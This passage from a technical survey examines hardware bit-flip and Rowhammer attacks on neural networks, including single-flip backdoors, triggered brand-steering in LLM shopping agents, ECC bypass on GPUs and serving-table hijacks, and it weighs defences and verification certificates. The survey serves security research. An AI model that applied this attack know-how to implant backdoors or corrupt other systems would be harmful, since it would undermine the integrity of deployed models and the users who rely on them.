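| None | 98.4% ± 0.2 | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
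| 40% | 98.3% ± 0.2 | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 98.3% ± 0.2 | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

The standard deviation across the five runs is 31 points, so the average is uncertain by about 14 points. The difference between 70.4% and 93.6% could therefore be due to chance, and Dangarikar and Merkel treat their results as showing the direction of an effect rather than its precise size.

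Under random faults, accuracy on attacked images fell by only 3 to 9 points more than accuracy on ordinary images at the five pruning levels tested. Results varied widely between runs, so even that difference is uncertain. The random faults damaged accuracy and robustness together, while the flips chosen by Ghavami and colleagues left accuracy mostly intact.

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) tested TRADES on photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing, and also concluded that it lowers fault tolerance. They simulated faults by forcing weights or whole units to zero. However, they judged fault tolerance by the gap between training and test accuracy, which is weaker evidence than measuring the damage directly. They reasoned that a network that overfits its training data also tolerates faults poorly.

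They also found that adding random noise to the inputs, gradients or weights during training improved fault tolerance. The harm may therefore come from training on worst-case changes rather than on altered inputs in general. Stutz and colleagues likewise improved tolerance by adding random bit errors during training.

None of the three studies flipped bits. Setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own magnitude, so zeroing has little effect on the many weights that are already small. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 quantization steps, however small the weight is. A network could tolerate hundreds of zeroed weights and still fail after one sign-bit flip, so these results do not establish how adversarial training affects tolerance to bit flips.

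### Wrong answers for one class or one image

Some attacks aim for a particular wrong answer. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) chose flips that made an 8-bit ResNet-18 label hens as geese. This took 27 flips on average, out of about 88 million weight bits, and worked on all the hen images in the test, though there were only 25. Hens are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so mislabelling all of them should lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the flips also disturbed other classes, and accuracy fell from 69.2% to 59.5%, enough for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

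On an actual computer, two bit flips made a CIFAR-10 classifier assign images of one class to another with a 98.6% success rate. Its accuracy on the other classes was 80.6% afterwards, compared with 91.6% overall before the attack.

Changing the network's answer for a single image reduces accuracy on other images much less. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) targeted 1,000 ImageNet images one at a time, flipping bits in the network's weights and leaving the images unaltered. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, every attack produced the chosen wrong class, with 7.4 flips on average, and accuracy fell only from 69.50% to 69.41%.

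The number of flips needed depended on the network. VGG-16 needed about 70. The researchers attribute this partly to its greater width, but doubling the width of ResNet-18 raised its count only to 8.5. A training method that discourages weights close to zero raised the count to 51, but it lowered accuracy before any attack by about six percentage points.

If a verifier had certified one of these images, the attack would make the property false at the reference input itself. Yet one extra error among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images lowers accuracy by 0.002 percentage points.

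### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger, but behave normally on other inputs. Attackers have traditionally created backdoors by tampering with training, but they can also create them by flipping bits in a trained network. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) describe their attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* as the first to do this from start to finish on real hardware.

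The number of flips needed has fallen from around 100 in the first simulations. Bai and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 on an 8-bit ResNet-18, and their trigger worked on 95.63% of images with an accuracy loss of 0.05%. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that one flip can be enough in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. They tested four networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

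| Network | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| VGG-16 | German traffic signs | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

These averages are for flips that had passed a screening on sample images, so they do not describe a typical flip. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried an attack that added a fixed pattern to the images without flipping a bit. It succeeded on 28.5% to 56.3% of images.

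The flip enlarges one weight in the last layer, and the trigger strongly activates the unit that feeds it. In the paper's illustration, the weight grows by 0.75, and the trigger raises the unit's activation from 0.1 to 10. By the earlier bound, the margin changes by at most 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 on the ordinary image and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on the triggered one.

A network can have a backdoor while many of its certificates remain true. A certificate for a small region around an ordinary image remains true if its margin exceeds the small change that the flip can cause there. The triggered images may lie outside every certified region, so misclassifying them contradicts no certificate. If a trigger is small enough to keep the image inside a certified region and it changes the predicted class, the certificate for that region is false.

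Quantised networks are also vulnerable. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports an average success rate of 98.9% with one flip and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. Quantisation limits how much a flip can change a weight, but this is not enough to prevent a backdoor.

These results do not show that one flip can implant a backdoor in every network. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes the floating-point result as holding for "some models". *ROBBIN* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that an attacker can flip any desired bit, when a memory chip may not allow it or may flip other bits as well.

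An attacker who supplies the network can train it in advance to be vulnerable to bit flips. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained networks that behave normally when released but need only about one flip to become malicious. Li and colleagues note that this attack changes the answer for one chosen input rather than for every input with a trigger. A certificate could be true of the released network without showing that a single flip would make it harmful.

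Bit flips can also add triggered behaviour to language models. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked six 8-bit language models working as shopping agents. When a request contained a chosen word, such as "sneakers", the agent recommended the attacker's preferred brand. The trigger worked in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases, and performance on other requests was between 90% and 100%. Another version of the attack changed which shopping service the agent used without changing the final recommendation.

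### Why tests on known inputs miss these changes

A deployed system can test itself by running the network on stored inputs and comparing its answers with stored answers. This works well for faults that ruin accuracy, but less well for faults that change few answers.

Suppose a fault changes the answer on 0.06% of inputs, equal to the average accuracy loss that Li and colleagues measured. A self-test with 100 random inputs would miss the fault 94% of the time, and a 95% chance of detecting it would require about 5,000 inputs. Testing more ordinary images would not reveal the triggered behaviour, because none of them contains the trigger.

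Whether a test detects these bit flips depends on its inputs and how it scores them. Testing each class separately would reveal that a network now labels every hen as a goose, even if overall accuracy barely changed. Running an attack on each stored image would probably reveal a large loss of robustness like the one Ghavami and colleagues caused, but it takes much more computation than an accuracy test. A test of an agent would also have to check which services the agent uses, since its final answer may be unchanged.

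A self-test would be more sensitive if it compared exact scores instead of classes. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the flip slightly changes a score on an ordinary image without changing the predicted class. But comparing exact scores requires reproducible arithmetic, which parallel hardware does not always provide.

The flip still can't be detected from exact scores if the affected unit is inactive on every stored input. In the four-bit example, the unit is inactive at (1, 1) after the flip from −3 to 5, so the stored inputs would have to include one that activates it, such as (0.7, 1.3).

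## Bit flips induced in real memory, and the limits of error correction

A researcher running a simulation can flip any stored bit, but an attacker on real hardware can flip only the bits in certain weak cells and has to get the victim's weights into those cells. Error correction, if enabled, then repairs most of the flips. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show how much these obstacles protect a stored network.

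### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Computers and graphics cards keep their working data in DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading any cell activates its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose its charge and flip, even if the program doesn't have permission to read or write that cell.

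Some cells use a charge to represent 1 and others use it to represent 0. Losing the charge therefore turns 1 into 0 in some cells and 0 into 1 in others.

Bits in newer processor memory tend to flip more easily. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers have added circuits that track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found access patterns that evade them.

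### What an attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on the same hardware as the victim, such as a GPU that a cloud provider's customers take turns using. The attacker's data and the victim's data also have to share a bank, which is a section of a memory chip. Lin and colleagues point out that this cannot happen if the provider gives each customer a separate partition of the GPU's memory. The attacker then has to influence where the system puts the victim's weights, so that they land on a weak cell.

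That cell must also match the target bit in position and direction. Operating systems usually allocate processor memory in pages of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits. Suppose an attacker can choose which physical page holds the data, but not where the data lies within the page. To flip one particular bit, the attacker then needs a weak cell at one of 32,768 positions that flips in one of two directions. If weak cells are spread evenly over these 65,536 possibilities, the number of suitable pages per gigabyte is

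weak cells per gigabyte / 65,536.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest attacks on DDR4 found up to 550,000 weak cells per gigabyte. At that rate, each gigabyte contains about eight pages suitable for flipping a particular bit. The first attack on a graphics card found only 16 weak cells per gigabyte, so finding one suitable page would take about 4,000 gigabytes. An attacker with so few weak cells can't choose a particular bit and has to target whichever weights can be moved onto those cells.

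### From processor memory to graphics cards

The early physical attacks targeted CPU memory. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to flip a chain of chosen bits in the weights of neural networks, an attack that Rakin and colleagues had simulated a year earlier. Tol and colleagues later used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor. Graphics cards were harder to attack because their memory responds more slowly, refreshes more often and has an undocumented layout.

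GPUHammer was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. With error correction turned off, hammering each of four memory banks for 30 hours revealed eight weak cells, at least one in every bank, or about one per 500 million bits. ResNet-50 with 16-bit weights takes up about 409 million bits, so a copy at a random location would cover less than one weak cell on average.

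They then attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. They made 50 attempts per network with each of four weak cells, moving the network a random distance in memory each time so that the cell held part of a different weight. Each weight starts at an even-numbered byte, so a given cell always holds the same bit of whichever weight is stored there. Two of the four cells held the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit multiplies an ordinary weight smaller than 1 by 65,536 (2^16).

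| Weak cell | Bit it holds in a 16-bit weight | ResNet-50 accuracy before | Lowest accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Top exponent bit | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| D3 | Top exponent bit | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| B1 | Lowest fraction bit | 80.26% | 80.24% |
| B2 | Fourth-highest fraction bit | 80.26% | 80.24% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts, but the attacker needed fewer. With cell D1, the five networks had lost an average of 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% after eight. The networks had no certificates, but any property certified for the correctly classified images would have failed on nearly all of them.

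With 32-bit weights, the damage was limited because none of the weak cells held the top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues had found in simulations that, for nearly half of a network's weights, flipping this bit does serious damage. Those weights were just as sensitive here, and Lin and colleagues expect that searching more banks would find a weak cell that holds the top exponent bit of one of them.

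The attack did not include 8-bit networks. However, the researchers published the position and direction of each flip, which shows how the same cells would change an 8-bit weight in two's complement:

| Weak cells | Bit within the byte | Direction | Change to an 8-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, C1, D2 | Lowest | 0 to 1 | Up 1 step |
| A1 | Fifth from lowest | 1 to 0 | Down 16 steps |
| B2, D1, D3 | Second from highest | 0 to 1 | Up 64 steps |
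| B3 | Sign bit | 1 to 0 | Up 128 steps |

A single flip can change an 8-bit weight in 16 ways, counting both directions of each bit, and the eight weak cells allow only four of them. Proving a property for these four changes would be easier than proving it for all 16, but the proof would depend on nobody finding another weak cell. The same research group later found about 14,000 weak cells per bank on a card of this model. BFAVerifier's fault model includes every single flip of a weight, so its proofs do not depend on a list of known weak cells.

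### How error correction works

NVIDIA recommended turning on the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to protect against GPUHammer. In its *GPUHammer* notice, AMD also cites ECC as protection for its own GDDR6 cards. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data, and the memory controller uses them to locate an error when it reads the block.

A small code of this kind has eight bits: seven in positions 1 to 7, and one extra. Four of the bits hold data and the others are check bits, set so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

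- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The whole block of eight bits.

If the bit in position 5 flips, groups A and C and the whole block become odd. Position 5 is the only one in A and C but not in B, so the controller can flip it back. Larger numbers of flips give less useful patterns:

| Positions flipped | A | B | C | Whole block | Response |
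|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | odd | even | odd | odd | Corrects position 5 |
| 3 and 5 | even | odd | odd | even | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | odd | odd | odd | odd | "Corrects" position 7 |

The pattern in the last row is the same as for a single flip in position 7, so the controller flips that bit too. The block now has four wrong bits but passes every check, and the controller records a successful correction.

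Ordinary ECC corrects one flip per block and detects two, but three can cause silent data corruption. All eight GPUHammer flips were single-bit, so ECC would have corrected them. On the A6000, enabling ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up 6.25% of the memory. Lin and colleagues write that systems leave it off by default.

### Enough flips to defeat ECC

GPUThor, published in August 2026, hammers the same kind of memory much more intensely. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, again with physically induced flips. The table gives their results for four banks per card with ECC off. A double or triple flip means two or three flips in the same 16 bytes, the block size they inferred for NVIDIA's ECC.

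| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found | Double flips expected by chance | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 263 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 48 | 0 |

The expected numbers come from a simple calculation. A block of 16 bytes has 128 bits, which form 8,128 pairs. If a small fraction p of all bits flip, independently of one another, the chance of a double flip in a block is about

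8,128 × p².

For every card, multiplying by the number of blocks in four banks gives a figure slightly below the observed count. Double flips therefore seem to occur mostly because there are so many single flips.

The rate of double flips grows with the square of the rate of single flips. On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer, which makes double flips about 50 million times as common. ECC was a good defence against GPUHammer because weak cells were so rare that the expected number of double flips on the entire 48 GB card was about 0.0001.

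Even at the new rates, ECC would correct about 99.6% of the flips on the four cards because each was the only flip in its block, but the remaining 0.4% is enough for an attack.

### What the researchers achieved with ECC on

The GPUThor paper demonstrates full control of the host computer with ECC enabled on only one card, the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the researchers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) nonetheless reports this result for all four cards. Press accounts also present the 387 double and two triple flips as ECC results, although the researchers counted them with ECC off.

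With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected. The detected errors occurred about once an hour according to the paper, but once every two hours according to CyberInsider (2026). Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. Such a crash produces no wrong answer, so it doesn't contradict a certificate, but it is still unsafe if it leaves a collision-avoidance system unable to give advice.

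Programs on the card could keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error was detected, and could still read the corrupted data. Failed corrections had often added more wrong bits to this data, for an average of about five wrong bits per error. A small network could finish a computation within 10 milliseconds, although the researchers did not test whether a wrong answer could leave the card before it stopped.

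They used both kinds of error to corrupt the card's page tables, which record where each program's data is, and from there took control of the host computer. An attacker with that much control can change any weight to any value with an ordinary write, and so no longer needs a weak cell in a useful position. They did not flip a network's weights directly in their ECC experiments.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA advises owners to keep ECC on but not rely on it alone. It also recommends using an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. NVIDIA says this can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. In the paper, the attack based on detected errors needed the IOMMU to be off, but the one based on the silent triple flip worked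 with it on.

### Which faults remain for a proof to cover

ECC removes most of the faults that BFAVerifier covers but leaves some that BFAVerifier does not cover. BFAVerifier allows any number of bit flips, but only in one weight at a time. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and a silent miscorrection usually leaves four wrong bits in it. If their positions are random, all four fall in the same weight about once in 10,000 cases. A proof for single-weight faults would therefore almost never apply to such an error.

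An 8-bit ACAS Xu network fills about 832 blocks, each with 341,376 possible triple flips, for a total of about 284 million such faults. The three flips determine the fourth, so a verifier given the error-correcting code could compute each damaged block exactly, but NVIDIA does not publish its code.

Lin and colleagues inferred that the card uses eight check bits for every 128 data bits, for a total of 136 bits per block. Eight check bits can guarantee both correction of every single flip and detection of every double flip only in blocks of up to 128 bits, including the check bits. If the inferred layout is right, the card must treat some double flips as single ones and silently miscorrect them. The researchers did not report any such case.

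### Cards with no known flips

Most GPUs in large data centres use stacked memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM2e. GPUThor found none in 1 GB of memory on each of several other cards, including an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and an A10, L4 and L40 with GDDR6.

The cards may still be vulnerable despite these results. Lin and colleagues suggest that they may have different built-in defences and need different access patterns. Laboratory tests of HBM2 chips, cited in the GPUHammer paper, have induced flips after about 20,000 activations of a row.

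Neither study tested a card with HBM3, HBM3e or GDDR7 memory, such as the H100 or the RTX 5090. Lin and colleagues say on their website that they expect these two cards to resist GPUHammer because the memory chips have built-in error correction, which probably hides single flips. They add that attacks causing several flips might get through. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

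### Faults in code

A running network also depends on program code, and code sits in the same kind of memory as weights. In two earlier studies, attackers used Rowhammer on processor memory to corrupt a library of numerical routines and the compiled program of a network. In both cases the network's answers became useless even though the weights did not change.

Many language model services compile the model while it runs and reuse the compiled parts for later requests. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the code on the main processor that chooses which compiled part to use and sends the work to the GPU. This code does none of the model's arithmetic. At each choice, it takes one of two branches, and flipping one bit of the code can make it take the wrong one.

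The researchers physically induced such flips in processor memory while four models, each with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, ran on a GPU. Some flips made the model produce gibberish and raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 7.23 million. Other flips sent each request down a slower path that gave exactly the same output but took 97 to 125 times as long.

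Both effects leave every weight intact, so comparing the stored weights with the verified file would not detect either one. The first makes the machine compute something other than f(x; θ). Under the second, the machine still computes f(x; θ), so any certificate about the output still holds. But an ACAS Xu certificate covers only which advice the network gives, not how long it takes, and correct advice that takes 100 times as long to compute may arrive too late to prevent a collision.

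### Faults in address tables

Language model services also depend on tables that record where data is stored. To avoid repeating work, a service keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed and divides them into numbered blocks. A table lists the blocks that belong to each user's request. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) showed in *BlockJack* that a bit flip in this table can make the model read another user's blocks.

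If the changed entry belongs to the attacker's request, the reply can reveal what the victim wrote, and if it belongs to the victim's request, text supplied by the attacker can steer the victim's reply. In a benchmark of 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care than before but still seemed to fit the patient's question, depending on which of seven models was tested and which of five other models judged the replies.

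As a proof of concept, the researchers used Rowhammer to physically induce both kinds of fault in vLLM, a widely used serving program. They emulated the faults in software for two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar. The benchmark percentages measure the effect of an entry pointing to the wrong block, not the probability that an attacker could cause it to do so.

Almost any flip in such a table can matter, because every bit of a block number helps determine which block the model reads, whereas many bits of a weight barely affect the output. However, the table is much smaller than the model, so an attacker has fewer cells to target.

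Language models of this size have no certificates, but a small verified network also relies on memory addresses to find its inputs and weights. If a flip changes the address of the input, the network may correctly compute f(x′; θ) for some other input x′. The certificate still holds for the stored weights, but the system can give the wrong answer for x.

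## Run-time protection and whether the certificate survives it

Memory ECC corrects most single bit flips, but some devices lack it and some errors get past it. Engineers can also protect the neural network itself, and researchers usually judge this protection by how much accuracy it preserves. The certificate also depends on whether the protected network is still the one that was verified when no fault has occurred.

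| Protection | Response to a bit flip | Does the original certificate cover the protected network without faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Separately stored hash or check bits | Detects or repairs it | Yes |
| Check bits hidden in the weights | Detects or repairs it | No, because hiding them changes some weights |
| Limits on activations | Reduces its effect | Only if no activation in the certified region exceeds the limits |
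| Fault-aware training | Makes fewer flips harmful | No, because training changes the weights |
| Run-time monitor | Raises an alarm | Yes |

### Checking that the weights are the verified ones

A device can check its weights without keeping a second copy by storing a hash, a short number computed from the verified weights, and later comparing it with a hash of the weights in memory. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, uses a 4-byte hash for each weight matrix. Random damage leaves such a hash unchanged in about one in four billion cases, but an attacker who knows the hash function can search for bit flips that leave it unchanged. In a 50 × 50 matrix of 8-bit weights, there are about 1.3 trillion ways to flip three bits, and about 310 of them would leave a 4-byte hash unchanged. A 32-byte hash would remove this weakness with little overhead.

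Some checks are weaker or cover fewer parameters. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes RADAR, which keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. RADAR has a reported detection rate of 96.1%, but one extra flip in the checksum defeats it. Abumandour and colleagues say that most defences check only the weights and leave out the high-precision biases and normalisation parameters that their own attack targets.

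DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer string of bits. In two's complement, one flip turns 5 into −3, but in the paper's example code this change takes seven flips. Attacks needed up to 7.6 times as many flips on 4-bit networks and 12.4 times as many on 8-bit ones. Decoding recovers the original weights, so the certificate still applies, but the code takes 50% to 125% more memory. Velčický and colleagues assume that the decoding program is safe because embedded devices usually keep programs in flash memory. On a server, the decoder would normally run from the same kind of memory as the weights.

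Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, designed a circuit that checks the weights on their way from memory to the processing units. It handles 16 weights of 8 bits at a time:

1. Before deployment, a program computes 14 check bits from the top seven bits of each weight.
2. It scrambles the check bits with a secret key and writes them over the lowest bits of 14 of the weights.
3. Whenever the accelerator fetches the block, the circuit recomputes the check bits and raises an alarm if they do not match.

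The circuit added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and caused no delay. Valid blocks differ in at least five bits, so the circuit detects up to four flips among the bits the code covers. The code covers only 126 of the block's 128 bits, leaving out the lowest bit of two weights. A flip in either of those bits appears to go undetected, although the paper reports that the circuit detects every single-bit flip. Five well-chosen flips can also turn one valid block into another. The secret key does not prevent this, because scrambling leaves the difference between two blocks unchanged.

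Writing check bits into the weights changes about half of the 14 weights by one step. The verifier therefore has to run on the file that already contains the check bits.

SANAI also uses an error-correcting code in software to repair weights in the most sensitive layers. With 12% of the bits in those layers flipped, a ResNet-18 still classified 93.06% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% without errors. This result assumes no errors in the layers holding the check bits. In this network, the code restores only the top three bits of each protected weight, and errors in the other five can still shift the weight by up to 31 steps. The code can therefore recover accuracy without restoring the verified weights.

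Rahaman and colleagues also tested SANAI against an attacker who knew the code. On a small language model, this attacker needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did without protection. When a secret key determined which weights shared a code block, the software corrected all damage from up to 1,300 errors.

### Limiting activations

Checking the weights does not detect faults in the arithmetic. Range limits can reduce the effect of faults in either because they act on the activations. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested such limits on three ImageNet classifiers that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. They set the limits by recording the smallest and largest activations at each protected point over about 143,000 training images. When an activation falls outside these limits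 at run time, the Ranger method moves it to the nearest limit, while Clipper sets it to zero.

The limits detected nearly all harmful random faults. When a single weight flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one, at least one activation left its range in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases. For activation flips, the figure was at least 99.4%, although about 18% of the alarms in VGG-16 came from faults that had not changed the answer. Without faults, the test images raised no alarms.

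Ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights made at least half of the correct answers wrong. Clipper reduced this to about 1% or less, but 22% of the runs on VGG-16 and 26% on AlexNet still produced infinity or "not a number". Geissler and colleagues assume that the system detects these values and either repeats the computation or switches to a fallback.

They combined such results in a prototype safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For each type of fault, they define

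probability of loss = probability of fault × [(1 − detection rate) + (1 − mitigation rate)].

The total risk is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. In a test with traffic-camera images, severe errors were those that made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as classifying a pedestrian as background. Range limits reduced severe errors by roughly the same proportion as errors overall. This supports a claim about average risk from random faults, but it does not bound the worst case over a certified region, and the tests included no attacker.

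Abumandour and colleagues found that Ranger did not reduce the success of their attack on any of six 8-bit networks. Such networks already limit their activations, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. Range limits also miss activations that are badly wrong but still within their normal range. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

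Protection also depends on which layers have limits. *Global Clipper* (2024) adds them to the linear layers inside a transformer's attention blocks, which earlier methods had left unprotected.

### Limits that preserve the certificate

Activation limits taken from sample images can invalidate a certificate. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that a limit below the largest normal activation may change the network's behaviour even without a fault. Geissler and colleagues saw no such change on their test images, but a certified region contains infinitely many inputs that no test set includes.

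A verifier can provide limits that avoid this problem. The following argument is a derivation from the definitions, not a result from these papers. Suppose the verifier has proved that a unit's activation a stays between l and u for every input in the certified region. The device replaces a with

min(max(a, l), u).

Without a fault, the activation a is already within the limits, so clipping changes nothing. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the clipped network gives the same output as the original for every input in the certified region, so the certificate also holds for the clipped network.

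If a fault occurs before the clipping step, the correct and faulty values after clipping both lie between l and u. They differ by at most u − l, so by the earlier bound the margin changes by at most (u − l) × G, where G is the combined gain of the later layers. If the fault affects several units in a layer, their contributions add up.

In the four-bit network, the verified ranges are [0, 0] for h₁ and [0.9, 1.1] for h₂. Each unit of change in h₂ changes the margin by 1/7, so faults in the hidden layer can change the margin by at most 0.2/7, or about 0.029, regardless of the number of flips or the size of the error. This is well below the certified margin of 0.129. The two critical sign flips remain because they are in the output weights, which are applied after clipping.

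But the clipped network predicts class 1 for every input, including (−1, −1), where the original network has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 and predicts class 2. If an input were known to be in the certified region, a device could return the proved class without running the network.

Useful limits therefore have to cover all the inputs the network handles, but wider limits give less protection. If both coordinates can range from −2 to 2, h₂ ranges from 0 to 2. The bound on the change in margin from a fault in h₂ then rises to 2/7, or about 0.286, and no longer guarantees that the certificate holds.

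A simple clipping program lets "not a number" values through, because comparing them with a limit always gives false. Limits for floating-point hardware need to be slightly wider to allow for rounding. Clipper's replacement value, zero, can lie outside the verified range. In the example, setting h₂ to zero would make the two scores equal.

If engineers prefer to set the clipping limits from sample images, they can verify the clipped network instead. Clipping a ReLU's output between 0 and u is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − u), which an ordinary verifier can handle.

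### Retraining and rescaling the network

Fault-aware training aims to reduce the number of critical bits. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, penalise the curvature of the training loss so that the loss rises less steeply when weights change. In a digit classifier with 21,840 parameters, this reduced the number of vulnerable parameters, by Hong and colleagues' 10% criterion, from 10,544 to 8,482, with almost no loss of accuracy.

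In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) train 8-bit networks to be less sensitive to sign-bit flips. A sign flip moves any weight in a layer by the same amount, so the damage depends mainly on the step size and on how strongly the loss responds to the flipped weight. Their training penalises both. In nine image classifiers, it reduced the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. They also flipped sign bits to check that training had not just hidden the sensitive weights from the search. The average rise in loss for the 100 worst flips fell from 0.031 to 0.009.

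Without error correction, an attacker who knew the weights still reduced the retrained ResNet-18 to chance accuracy within 50 flips. With an error-correcting code protecting the most sensitive 1% of weights, the network kept about 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs and after 500 in two. An ordinarily trained network with the same protection fell to 26% after 200 flips. Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that the code corrected every flip in a protected bit and did not simulate the code itself.

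In their tests, Hessian-aware training left the number of sensitive weights almost unchanged. Pranto and colleagues counted vulnerable parameters in floating-point networks, where flips in other bits cause most of the damage, so the two findings may be compatible.

Training has to come before verification because it changes the weights. Having fewer sensitive weights does not show that any particular certificate survives, since flipping one remaining critical bit is enough to void it.

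Other defences change the network's structure. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) cites accuracy losses of 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points for four such defences. One of them, Aegis, adds classifiers to intermediate layers and picks one at random for each answer, so every classifier that could be picked needs its own certificate. Abumandour and colleagues needed a median of six bit flips to defeat Aegis, compared with four for the unprotected network.

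Some methods change the weights only while they are in storage. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) multiplies each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divides by it after reading them. The division also shrinks the error from a flip. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, this raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 from 14.4% to 68.8%. In floating point, multiplying and dividing by a power of two restores the exact weights unless a number overflows or underflows, so the certificate still applies. Other constants can change the last digits of the weights.

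To save time, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh also tried dividing only the final scores. Even without faults, this lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%, so the original certificate does not cover that version.

*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) trains a network with a function that keeps its weights within a fixed range, and applies the function again when the device reads them, so even a flip in the top exponent bit usually cannot push a weight outside the range. The verifier has to use the function's outputs as the weights.

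### Watching for symptoms

Run-time monitors look for signs that a network is behaving abnormally. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations close to zero. A classifier compares them with statistics from the undamaged network. Its performance depended on which bits of a floating-point weight had flipped:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed faults |
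|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Detection accuracy was at least 93.8% against attackers who knew the monitored statistics and tried to keep them normal. Even the lowest false alarm rate in the table would be a problem in practice. If 2% of inputs cause a false alarm, a device that processes ten inputs per second would raise one every five seconds on average.

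The estimated overhead is under 3% for energy, under 4% for chip area and about 10% for running time. The area and energy figures are for a small neural classifier designed to fit on the chip, whereas the detection results come from a larger set of classifiers running in software.

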